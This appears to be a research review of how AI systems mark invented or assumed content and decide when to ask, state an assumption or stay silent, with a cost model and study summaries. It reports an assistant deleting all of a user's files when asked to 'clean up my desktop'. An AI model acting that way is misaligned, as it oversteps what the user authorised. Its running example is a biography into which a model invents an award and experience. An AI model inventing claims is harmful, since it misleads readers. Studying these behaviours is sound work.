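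A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for several kinds of mark together, such as metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is reliable enough. It also distinguished "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. Two labels are more informative than one, but they still classify whole works. "AI-assisted" could mean that a model removed dust from Hale's photograph or replaced the face.

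The marking duty also exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. A provider might reasonably treat sharpening a photograph as standard editing and leave the result unmarked, even though sharpening could put the false name on Hale's badge.

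## When should a model ask, state an assumption, or say nothing?

Every mark takes time to read, and even a short biography contains too many additions to mark each one. When a request leaves something open, a model can ask the user, make an assumption and state it, or make one without mentioning it. The best choice depends on how likely the assumption is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

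### A simple cost comparison

Suppose an assumption has a chance q of being wrong. An error that nobody notices causes a loss L, and repairing an error that the user does notice costs R. A stated assumption costs s to read, and the user notices a stated error with probability d. A question costs a and, in the simplest case, removes the error. The expected costs are then:

- Silence: qL
- Stating: s + q(1 − d)L + qdR
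- Asking: a

When a model states an assumption, the user always incurs s. If the assumption is wrong, the user also incurs either L for missing the error or R for repairing it.

The table uses L = 50, R = 10, d = 0.7, s = 1 and a = 5. These values are illustrative, and the unit could be minutes of the user's time.

| Chance that the assumption is wrong | Silence | Stating | Asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
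| 1% | 0.5 | 1.22 | 5 | Silence |
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5 | Stating |
| 20% | 10 | 5.4 | 5 | Asking |

With these figures, the model should say nothing when the chance that its guess is wrong is up to about 4%, state the assumption from there to 18%, and ask above that. English is almost certainly the right language for Robin Hale's biography, so the model needn't mention it. It could state that it used the third person, since a few conference programmes prefer "I". If the chance that "she" is wrong is 20%, the model should ask which pronoun to use.

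Stating costs less than silence when

qd(L − R) > s

Stating an assumption therefore helps only when the user notices that it is wrong and can fix the error with less trouble than it would otherwise cause. If users noticed only a quarter of the wrong assumptions that a model stated, stating them would never be the best option, whatever the value of q.

Stating an assumption also has no advantage when the damage is already done. If an agent has sent an email to the wrong person, a note afterwards repairs very little, so R is about as large as L. The model should then ask before acting if q is above a/L, which is 10% with these numbers. If the loss from an unnoticed error were 500 instead of 50 and R were still 10, asking would be the best option when q is above about 2.5%.

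The comparison applies to choices the model has to make. It doesn't justify inventing an award and labeling it an assumption, because leaving the award out does no harm. A model can also sometimes avoid a choice. Writing about Hale without "he" or "she" is less trouble than asking, if the result reads well.

The hardest number to obtain is probably q, because drafts that agree can all be wrong. A company could count how often users correct a particular assumption, but this would miss errors that users don't notice.

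### Yes-or-no questions for programmers

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) tested Aporia, a programming assistant that asks many questions. Aporia takes a goal, such as adding access control to a website, and generates yes-or-no questions about it, like "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" The programmer can read arguments for each answer, see the relevant code and add a comment. Aporia keeps the answers in an editable list called the Decision Bank and writes tests for each one. It changes the code only when the programmer tells it to.

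Fourteen programmers each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, a coding agent that writes a plan and only occasionally asks questions. Both assistants used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks were to add features to a website for managing conference papers, and both left many choices open.

Afterwards, the programmers described the rules their code followed, without looking at the code. One wrote that "unrelated users can see nothing", but the code let anyone open a paper's PDF. On average, 4.7% of the described rules conflicted with the code when programmers used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they used Claude Code. Each person described about 11 rules per task, so the difference is a little under one rule per task. Kasibatla and colleagues' statistical model estimates a 79% reduction, though the raw averages imply about 61%.

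Programmers answered 13.5 times as many questions with Aporia as with Claude Code, yet reported no significant difference in workload. Average mental demand was 2.50 with Aporia and 2.43 with Claude Code. With 14 people, the study could easily miss a moderate difference, but it suggests that a well-designed question can take little effort to answer. In early trials, programmers had to write out their own answers, and too many questions at once overwhelmed them. Kasibatla and colleagues switched to yes-or-no questions and showed five at a time. Four people in the main study still found some questions irrelevant, and one of them called some "too obvious".

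The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, because Aporia also had the Decision Bank and the tests. The Decision Bank is a list of stated choices, and the programmers rated it higher than the questions (4.4 against 4.1 out of 5). They used it to recall what they had decided, which probably helped them describe their code. The conflict rate measures how well people understood the result, not how good the code was.

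The programmers still overlooked some choices. On average, they failed to mention 1.71 rules in their code when using Aporia and 2.57 when using Claude Code, a difference that could be due to chance. In Wu's trials, questions asked before coding also missed many choices.

Asking a question also doesn't remove an error if the user answers without thinking. One programmer admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of Aporia's questions. This is a problem for marking because a choice the user approved looks like requested content. If Hale absent-mindedly clicked "yes" to "Should the biography use 'she'?", the record would show the pronoun as Hale's decision.

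Many of the programmers said they would want Aporia for critical tasks or when they were unsure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small edits or clear goals. This roughly agrees with the earlier comparison, because a critical task has a large L and an unclear goal makes any guess more likely to be wrong.

### People check less after answering questions

The simple comparison also assumes that a question affects only the choice it is about. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that questions also change how people treat the answer that follows. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, renting an apartment or planning a trip. Half got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers.

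Every participant judged three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement that was still on the screen. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install it personally or have someone else do it, then follow that preference but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could accept the recommendation unchanged or request changes.

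| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made participants feel better understood and reduced the share of recommendations they wanted changed to suit their preferences from 19% to 11%. Few participants found the questions an effort to answer. But participants also felt less need to double-check the recommendations, and accepted more of the faulty ones.

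The extra acceptance was mostly on topics the assistant had asked about. Participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations with an error on one of those topics and 43% of those with an error elsewhere, which is close to the 39% for people who got no questions. Someone who has just discussed the installation may feel it is settled and not check the delivery date. Alternatively, people may look less closely at a paragraph that matches their own choice. Zheng and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because the questions always came with a personalised answer.

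This side effect can change which option is cheapest. With the illustrative costs, asking beats stating by only 0.4 when q is 20%. Suppose the answer also has a chance p of containing another error, and the question makes the user 13 percentage points more likely to miss it, as in the study. The question then costs an extra

p × 0.13 × (50 − 10) = 5.2p

Asking loses its advantage once p is above about 8%. This calculation assumes that people don't check less when the model states an assumption. They might, but the study had no group that saw stated assumptions.

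The expected loss from silence can also be lower than the formula gives, because users catch some errors without help. In the study, participants who got no questions correctly described the planted error in 38% of the faulty recommendations. If users caught unstated assumptions at that rate, the expected loss from silence would be 1.74 instead of 2.5 when q is 5%, which is lower than the expected loss from stating the assumption. The real rate is probably lower, because these participants could compare the recommendation with a list of requirements, whereas an unstated assumption concerns something nobody wrote down.

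Even participants who later reported noticing the specific problem had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time, so d in the formula should be the chance that the user both notices a stated error and acts on it.

The decisions were imaginary, so participants had less reason to check than someone buying a lock. Most said they usually check AI answers, so people who check less might accept more errors.

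Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant could show which requirements it had checked and which parts of the answer rest on assumptions, which would combine asking with stating. They also propose that the assistant run extra checks on the topics it asked about, since users are least likely to find errors there.

### When to stop asking

A model that asks still has to choose a useful question and stop asking at the right time. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures this with RegretBench, a test in which a model talks to a simulated user. The user's first message has several possible meanings, and only the simulator has access to the right one. The model can ask questions for up to five turns before it has to choose a meaning.

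The score for a conversation is

R = U − C − P

In this formula, R is the score, not the cost of repair. U is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise. C rises with the length of the model's output, and P adds penalties for events such as irrelevant or redundant questions. *Regret* is how far the model's average score falls below that of a reference strategy that plans its questions with knowledge of the possible meanings.

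Models that are right equally often can have very different scores. The table shows six of the 16 configurations that Ta and colleagues tested on factual questions.

| Model | Right meaning | Average turns spent asking | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 |
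| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.2% | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.27 |

K2-V2 almost never asked and was usually wrong. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 found the right meaning equally often, but Llama needed nearly twice as many turns. K2-Think V2 asked about four times as often as DeepSeek V4 Flash but had almost the same success rate. K2-Think V2's very low score comes mainly from its long output, not from bad questions. The scoring formula might penalize long messages more than a real user would, or extra questions less.

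Ta and colleagues also scaled regret so that 0 means as good as the reference strategy and 1 means no better than the best immediate answer. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.56, so it gained less than half of what good questions could have added.

In product search, where the model had to find out which of several items the user wanted, none of the three models tested did clearly better than answering immediately. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.99 on the regret scale, Qwen 3.5 Flash 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01. Grok used the most turns, nearly three per request. Shoppers often have several preferences, so their answer to one question may not be enough to identify the product.

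The value of asking also depends on how the user replies. With a cooperative user, Qwen 3.5 Flash spent about one turn asking and found the right meaning in 71% of conversations. When the simulated user was vague, it spent two turns and succeeded in 67%. It is therefore too optimistic to assume that a question takes a fixed amount of effort and removes the error when users don't know what they want. These users' requests are also the ones that most need clarifying.

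Simulated users can't get annoyed or stop reading. Ta and colleagues kept only requests whose ambiguity was visible in the wording, which probably made it easier to decide when to ask. The score also gives no credit for stating an assumption. A model that answered one interpretation of the request and named the others would get no credit if it picked the wrong one, even if the user could correct it in a few words.

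### Stated assumptions in long research reports

A *deep research agent* searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested what happens when the user's question leaves out important details. It took questions from three existing test sets and removed the scope (such as a place or period), replaced technical terms with general words, removed preferences about the answer, or made all three changes. The agents DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools then answered both the complete and the vague versions. An AI judge scored every report on how well it answered the complete question.

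On the vaguest versions, average scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test set. The citations didn't get significantly worse, so users could receive a well-supported report on the wrong topic. In one case, a question about bleeding after tonsil surgery no longer mentioned the surgery. The new report focused on patients coughing up blood, and its score halved.

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of its runs on the vaguest questions, but in less than 2% when only the scope was missing. The other two agents, Tongyi and DR Tulu, asked in at most 2% of runs on the vaguest questions in any test set. The agents stated assumptions more often, but the rate ranged from 6% of Tongyi's runs on one test set to 51% of DR Tulu's on another. In most of the remaining runs, the agent showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

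In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that missed the gap. The researchers suggest that agents may miss a gap when the missing detail is easy to guess, and notice it when the question is truly unclear. If so, the reports on unclear questions would have been worse even without a stated assumption.

The scoring also left out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. In one question, "a fungus" replaced the name of a species that traps worms in nets. DR Tulu's report stated that it would interpret "trapping nets" in two ways, one of which had nothing to do with worms. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The judge compared the report with the original question, but a user who read that sentence could have supplied the name. The study measured the loss from wrong assumptions, but not how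 many of them a user would notice or how easily the user could fix them.

Repairs take a lot of effort in this kind of work because the agent may have to repeat the whole search. If the repair penalty in the illustrative example rises from 10 to 40, stating an assumption in the finished report is never the best option. Silence is best below 10%, and asking is best above it.

An agent can avoid much of the work wasted on wrong assumptions by stating its assumptions before it starts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a version of this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show its plan at the start of a response so that the user can correct it while the model works. A user who spots a wrong assumption in the plan can fix it in seconds, and the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer, as it would after asking a question.

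In these results, missing scope or technical terms usually lowered the score more than missing preferences did. An agent that can ask only one question should probably ask about the period or the species rather than the format of the report.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both cover incomplete requests. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a February 2025 rule from OpenAI's document, the Model Spec: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The rule is a *guideline*, the document's lowest level of authority, so users and developers can override it implicitly, for example through the context of a request. If a company's software accepts only a bare number, a model could reasonably conclude that it should leave out its assumptions.

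The October 2025 version from OpenAI (2025) also gives an example of a model acting on a bad guess, in which a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the model should identify which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". This amounts to weighing q and L, though the passage doesn't set a threshold.

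Since September 2025, the Model Spec has also had rules for agents that act for the user. OpenAI compares an agent to a consultant who may do only what the client has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly. Agents should prefer actions that they can undo, and should minimise and disclose those that they can't. Suppose Hale asks an agent to update a biography on the conference website, and the agent is also about to replace the photograph. It could keep the old photograph and tell Hale about the change, so that a mistake would be easy to fix. Telling Hale after the old file is gone would be much less useful.

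An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises in a request, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI revised the document more thoroughly on 29 October. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's announcements, the new version has five main values, including "faithfulness to human intent" and "honesty and transparency". It also gives more guidance on understanding what people want, revises the rules on controlling and communicating side effects, and changes some default behaviour. It is unclear from the announcement whether the guideline on stating assumptions has changed.

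OpenAI's models don't always follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports an overall compliance rate of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. These rates cover the whole Spec, so a model could score well and still rarely state its assumptions.

Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, says they should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude would be reading "write a short biography" too literally if it returned only Hale's name, job and city, and too liberally if it added an award to make the biography more impressive. This principle helps a model choose what to add, but a model could follow it and still not tell Hale that it had assumed the biography should be in the third person.

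## Do readers notice and use the marks?

Readers react to marks in finished text, but in most experiments the marks changed their attitudes more than their actions. The clearest benefit was in a study of code, where highlighting the words that programmers were likely to change sped up their work.

These experiments tested marks that show whether a source supports a claim, how confident the model is, or whether an AI wrote the words. None tested marks for requested, inferred and invented content, and the marks they did test can fail to identify invented details. In Robin Hale's biography, for example, the model could be confident about the invented "over ten years' experience", and a web page about a different Robin Hale could seem to support the invented "award-winning".

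A mark can make readers more sceptical, lead them to check a claim, or change what they accept. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats these as separate outcomes in its review of earlier experiments. A mark can make readers more sceptical without leading them to check the claim or change what they accept.

### Less trust but no more editing

PaperTrail (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) is a chatbot that answers questions about research papers. It splits each answer into claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the papers. The reader can see which of the answer's claims have support, which have none, and which of the papers' claims the answer left out. Most forms of marking can't show such omissions.

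In the study, 26 NASA researchers and engineers each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words that discussed four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a version with ordinary links to source passages for the other.

| Average | Source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the draft (1 = no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
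| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks on the evidence features | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Only the drops in trust and usability were statistically significant. The drop in trust was moderate (d = 0.44, a little under half a standard deviation), yet people kept about as much of the AI's text as before. More than half mentioned a lack of time, since the guideline was 20 minutes per draft and the chatbot was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

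In this design, the marks also had little chance to affect the editing. They appeared on the chatbot's answers instead of the drafts, so a participant who doubted a sentence had to ask about it before seeing any marks, and people sent only about four messages per draft. The amount of editing is also a rough measure, because someone who checked a claim and found it correct would leave it unchanged, as would someone who never checked.

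The results could also overstate how much people use marks. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they had rushed through without using the interface. Such readers are the most likely to ignore marks in ordinary work.

### Unlikely words and likely edits

A language model writes in small units of text called tokens and gives each possible token a probability. A tool can easily highlight low-probability tokens, but these aren't necessarily mistakes. A new function could have dozens of sensible names, so any one of them is improbable. These highlights would therefore flag many harmless defaults.

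In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared highlights on low-probability tokens with highlights on tokens that a programmer would probably change. To find the latter, they had nine programmers correct code from Codex, an early OpenAI model, and recorded their edits. One program had 1 where it needed −1. The likely-edit highlights marked that number, while the low-probability highlights marked the function's name.

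Thirty other programmers then worked with highlights on the code they were likely to edit, highlights on the code the model had given a low probability, or no highlights. They finished faster and made more targeted changes when the highlights marked likely edits. Highlighting low-probability code gave no benefit over plain code.

This is the best evidence that marks can help, but the likely-edit highlights had an unusual advantage because people had already corrected the same programs. A real tool would have to predict edits to new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on records of how programmers change AI suggestions. The same approach might work for assumptions, since a company could learn which ones its users correct most often.

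Marks based on probability can also make people less careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw plain answers. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on the improbable words. Everyone could search the web and open links to check the answers.

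People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw plain answers. The other two kinds of score didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did less outside checking. None of the marks reliably improved accuracy, though the questions may have been too hard for any mark to help. The three displays looked different and used different calculations, so the level of detail may not explain the results.

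An earlier experiment that Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe found the opposite effect on agreement. Marking uncertain words made people less likely to rely too much on the model, but it often slowed them down and didn't reliably help them rely on the model at the right times. So it is unclear whether such marks generally make readers more or less cautious.

Even an accurate confidence score may not lead to better decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which scores brought people's trust closer to the model's real accuracy without improving their choices. Among answers with the same score, people still couldn't tell which were wrong. An origin mark could be more useful to someone like Hale, who can tell without research whether "award-winning" is true once the mark points it out.

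For most other readers, finding the evidence is the harder part. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that labels each claim in a summary as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. The experiment used the same labels throughout and varied only the layout of the source documents, so it doesn't show whether the labels help. People made more accurate judgements with less effort when they used either of two map-like layouts instead of a plain list. The gains were clearest when they had to find the relevant documents.

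### Too many marks

Readers may stop looking at marks if there are too many. Some NASA participants complained about clutter. The programmers in the highlighting study preferred shading to exact probabilities, and wanted to choose how doubtful a token had to be before the tool highlighted it. In the medical study, the group that saw shaded words could already set such a threshold, but still agreed with the AI more.

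The obvious remedy is to show fewer marks, and only where a mistake would matter most. In Hale's biography, the award and the ten years' experience would be marked, but not the formal tone. The code experiment supports this indirectly, because the highlights that helped were on words that needed work. But it compared two kinds of highlight, and none of these studies compared a few marks with many of the same kind. Wu's AssumptionMiner colours its cards by severity, but Wu didn't test whether developers pay more attention to the red ones.

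Using fewer marks also leaves more of the text unmarked, which can mislead readers in a different way.

### Trust in unmarked text

If a tool marks five claims in a report, readers may assume that it has checked the rest. They have some reason to trust the unmarked claims more, since those should contain fewer errors if the marks are useful. The danger is that readers stop checking them altogether.

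Whether checking only the marked claims does harm depends on how many errors the marks cover. Takano's résumé reviewer had a list of true claims but no marks, and removed about 55% of the new unsupported claims. If marks covered only 40% of such claims, a similar reviewer who checked nothing else would remove at most 40%, fewer than Takano's reviewer removed without marks.

The evidence that marks make people trust the unmarked parts of an answer more is indirect. In the medical study, people who saw a score for each step did less outside checking, and Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that they relied on the model and its scores instead. Zheng and colleagues found a similar drop in checking after clarifying questions. Neither study measured this effect on unmarked parts. A direct test would plant errors in unmarked sentences and compare how many readers catch them with and without marks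 elsewhere on the page.

One remedy is to mark everything, including content the user supplied or that has support, so that a missing mark has no meaning. This conflicts with the need for fewer marks, unless marks for safe content stay hidden until the reader asks for them.

Another remedy is to warn readers that the marks are incomplete. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a survey experiment that could test such a warning. Respondents imagine a social media platform that automatically labels AI-made posts. One group also learns that the system can miss AI content and wrongly label human work. Both groups then rate the same four posts for accuracy and trustworthiness and say how willing they would be to verify them. The labels apply to whole posts on an imaginary platform, so the results might not carry over to marks on single claims.

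### Accepting highlighted changes

Readers can also see a mark and approve the text anyway. *TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tool that arranges a long document as a tree of sections. When its AI assistant suggests a change, a window shows the original and new text side by side with the differences highlighted, and the document doesn't change until the user confirms.

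Twelve university students used both TreeWriter and Google Docs with Google's Gemini assistant, in random order. With each tool, they edited a 4,000-word article and wrote an 800-word essay. They rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7 with TreeWriter and 3.75 with Google Docs. One noticed that the AI had turned a point about plagiarism into one about cheating. Yet many said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely.

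The study shows that highlighting and a confirmation button don't guarantee careful reading. They may still help, but the study didn't measure this, because nobody used TreeWriter without them and the researchers didn't count careless approvals. People may also check less carefully than they say. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants who said they fully verified a model's output had accepted its summaries uncritically.

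Requiring more effort from users before they accept a suggestion might work better. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) summarises earlier experiments with interfaces that make people think before they use an AI suggestion. These interfaces reduced over-reliance but were often less pleasant to use. Most research of this kind has used questions with right and wrong answers, so the findings may not apply to editing prose.

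The type of decision probably matters. Hale can press "accept" without reading the sentence, but has to read it to answer "Which award?" or fill in a blank in the draft. None of these studies compared a question or a blank with an accept button.

### When the mark disappears

Many writing tools show where a suggestion came from only until the user accepts it. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested an editor that shows each AI suggestion in grey, then turns it black like the rest of the text once the writer accepts it. The 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma.

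About 30% of the words in the proposals and cover letters came from the AI. On a 7-point scale, people felt less that the text was their own than they did for the email, by 1.03 points for the proposal and 0.85 points for the cover letter. The proposal and cover letter tasks both used the grey text, so the study can't show whether the grey text helped people stay aware of the AI's part. Some of the difference may also be due to the three documents being of different kinds.

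For half the participants, the AI imitated the style of a writing sample they supplied. This raised their sense of ownership by 0.43 points, even though their texts contained about five percentage points more AI wording. The feeling that a text is one's own is therefore a poor guide to who wrote it. Without the imitation, some suggestions for cover letters sounded more confident than the applicant's own sentences justified. An applicant who accepted one would have an unmarked exaggeration in the letter.

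People also forget what the AI contributed. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people for ideas about problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each person ended up with 40 ideas and a sentence about each one. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so the idea, the sentence, both or neither could come from the chatbot. A week later, participants saw the sentences again and had to say where each idea and its wording had come from.

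| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Idea's source correct | Sentence's source correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The 37.7% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. When people had written a sentence about the AI's idea, they usually remembered the idea as their own. They were nearly as confident in these answers as in their answers about work they had done alone (80 versus 85 on a 100-point scale).

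The test may exaggerate the problem, because participants saw only the sentence and not the original idea. They may have recognised their own wording and assumed the idea was theirs too. But people who reread an old document also see only the sentences. Suppose a conference organiser asks a model what to put in Hale's biography, the model suggests an award, and the organiser writes the sentence. A week later, the organiser might well remember the award as something Hale had mentioned.

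An AI can influence people's writing without leaving copied words to mark. Welzel and Vincent had 47 people do two writing tasks about a short story, one of them with an AI suggestion. People mostly didn't copy the suggestion, but their wording and tone moved slightly towards the AI's. The average share of distinct words their writing had in common with the AI's rose from 9.3% to 10.8%.

Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with a live meter showing how closely the draft resembled AI text that the writer had pasted in. The four students who tried it generally found that it made them more aware of the AI's influence. One tried to lower the reading, while another decided there was room to rely on the AI more.

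A tool can also keep the marks on screen permanently. *Souffleur* (Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist, 2026) does this for spoken conversations with an AI. Its phone display lists the topics, each with a coloured dot. The dot is orange if the person said at least 65% of the words on that topic, blue if the AI did, and split between the two colours otherwise.

A study of 48 people compared Souffleur with a plain transcript and found no reliable difference in how much people remembered. Summaries written afterwards contained 22% of the main points with Souffleur and 27% with the transcript, but the study was small enough to miss all but large effects. The transcript also showed who had said what, and the researchers didn't ask participants which ideas had come from the AI, so the value of Souffleur's colours is still unknown.

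### Readers who never saw the request

Hale can reread the request and knows whether the award exists, but a programme editor who receives the biography by email usually has neither the request nor that knowledge. TreeWriter's designers also had eight researchers use it for two months to write a 25,000-word review article and two grant proposals. One of the researchers found it hard to tell human text from AI text in sections that other people had written.

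The mark "You didn't ask for this" is useful to Hale but means little to the editor, who doesn't know what Hale asked for. The editor needs to know whether Hale has confirmed the award. Even a perfect record of the request wouldn't settle that, because Hale could have typed a false claim or approved an invented one without reading it.

None of these experiments gave marked text to someone who hadn't seen the request. Such a reader may be more suspicious of marked claims than the person who made the request, but less able to correct them. If the editor sees "award-winning" with a mark beside it, the editor can only print it, delete it or ask Hale.

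## What does marking cost in fluency, length and usefulness?

Marks can break up an answer's prose, add length, and weaken the content because the model has to write and annotate at the same time. They can also lower the answer's ratings if people prefer answers that sound sure. Most of the evidence concerns citations, required output formats and expressions of doubt, so it gives only a rough idea of how much marking invented content would worsen an answer.

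### One biography, three ways

The table shows the first draft of Robin Hale's biography in three versions: without marks, with a tag on every part that has a clear origin, and with one note at the end.

| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | Robin Hale is an award-winning nurse on a children's ward in Leeds. She brings over ten years' experience to her work. | 21 |
| Fully tagged | [Requested: Robin Hale] is an [invented: award-winning] [requested: nurse on a children's ward in Leeds]. [Guess: She] brings [invented: over ten years' experience] to [guess: her] work. | 27 |
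| Closing note | Robin Hale is an award-winning nurse on a children's ward in Leeds. She brings over ten years' experience to her work. Not in your details: the award, the ten years' experience and the pronoun "she". | 35 |

The tags add only six words, but they interrupt two sentences six times. The version with the note reads better because it leaves the sentences intact, though the note adds 14 words.

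The 14-word note makes the text two-thirds longer because the biography is very short. A note's length depends on the number of additions, and the same note would make a 300-word biography less than 5% longer. Takano's unguarded résumés had an average of 6.8 unsupported or altered claims. Listing them at five words per claim would take about 34 words. Listing every default would take far more.

Extra length doesn't necessarily put people off. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the more verbose answer tends to win. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely such votes follow various traits on a scale from −1 to 1, and verbosity scored 0.16 and concision −0.09. But voters may be rewarding extra information about their question, which a list of assumptions doesn't provide. Tastes also differ. *Abstract Priorities,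 Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

Marks cost more when an answer has a fixed maximum length, because they take space from the content.

### Fluency in AI search

The best-known evidence of a conflict between citation support and readability comes from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), in which people rated cited answers from four AI search engines. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations (89.5% supported their sentence) but the lowest ratings out of 5 for fluency (4.40) and usefulness (4.34). YouChat had the least accurate citations (63.6%) and the highest ratings (4.59 and 4.62). Across the four systems, the correlation between citation accuracy and usefulness was −0.96.

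Four systems are very few for a correlation, and their fluency ratings differed by only 0.19 points. The problem was probably copying rather than the citations themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest that the systems with more accurate citations copied more from their sources. When someone asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution. The citations were accurate, but the answer didn't address the question. A model can mark an award as invented without copying anything, so origin marks may not have this effect. The study also didn't compare cited prose with uncited prose.

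Newer studies differ on whether people like citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on answers from AI systems that search the web. People favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) helped almost as much as supporting ones (0.285).

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found the opposite among 102 researchers who compared 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. After adjusting for length and content, an extra standard deviation of citations (roughly the usual gap between two answers) lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. Citing a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8 points. The votes came from a platform described in *SciArena* (2025), which reports that its expert voters preferred citations that supported the claim.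 People who know a subject may be more likely to see extra citations as clutter.

Even the favourable results may not apply to origin marks, because a citation suggests that a claim has support, while the tag "invented" means that it has none.

### Writing and annotating at once

A model that has to follow a format may also write worse content. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) define this cost as

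format tax = performance in free text − performance in the required format

Lee and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems, and five on writing. When the models had to write directly in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, their writing scores fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points out of 100. The researchers then removed the markup and had the AI judge score the plain text. The scores hardly changed, so the writing itself had become worse.

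Most of the loss on reasoning problems came from the instruction to use a format, not from software that enforced the format. An instruction to tag every addition could have a similar effect. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that telling models to avoid certain words also reduced the quality of their answers, by 14% to 48%.

Writing first and formatting afterwards recovered much of the lost quality, shrinking the drop in writing scores to between 0.5 and 7.0 points, but it used about twice as many tokens. A method that adds fewer tokens may work for reasoning. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model reasoned freely and then switched to the required structure within the same answer, which added only 5 to 20 tokens.

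The loss in performance may be disappearing in newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing on the reasoning problems when they received only the formatting instruction. But Lee and colleagues didn't report their scores for writing, the task that matters most for Hale. And when software forced GPT-5.4 nano to use XML, a format with labelled tags, its mathematics score fell by 59 points, and it sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of solving the problem.

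Some of the earlier losses may also have had other causes. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

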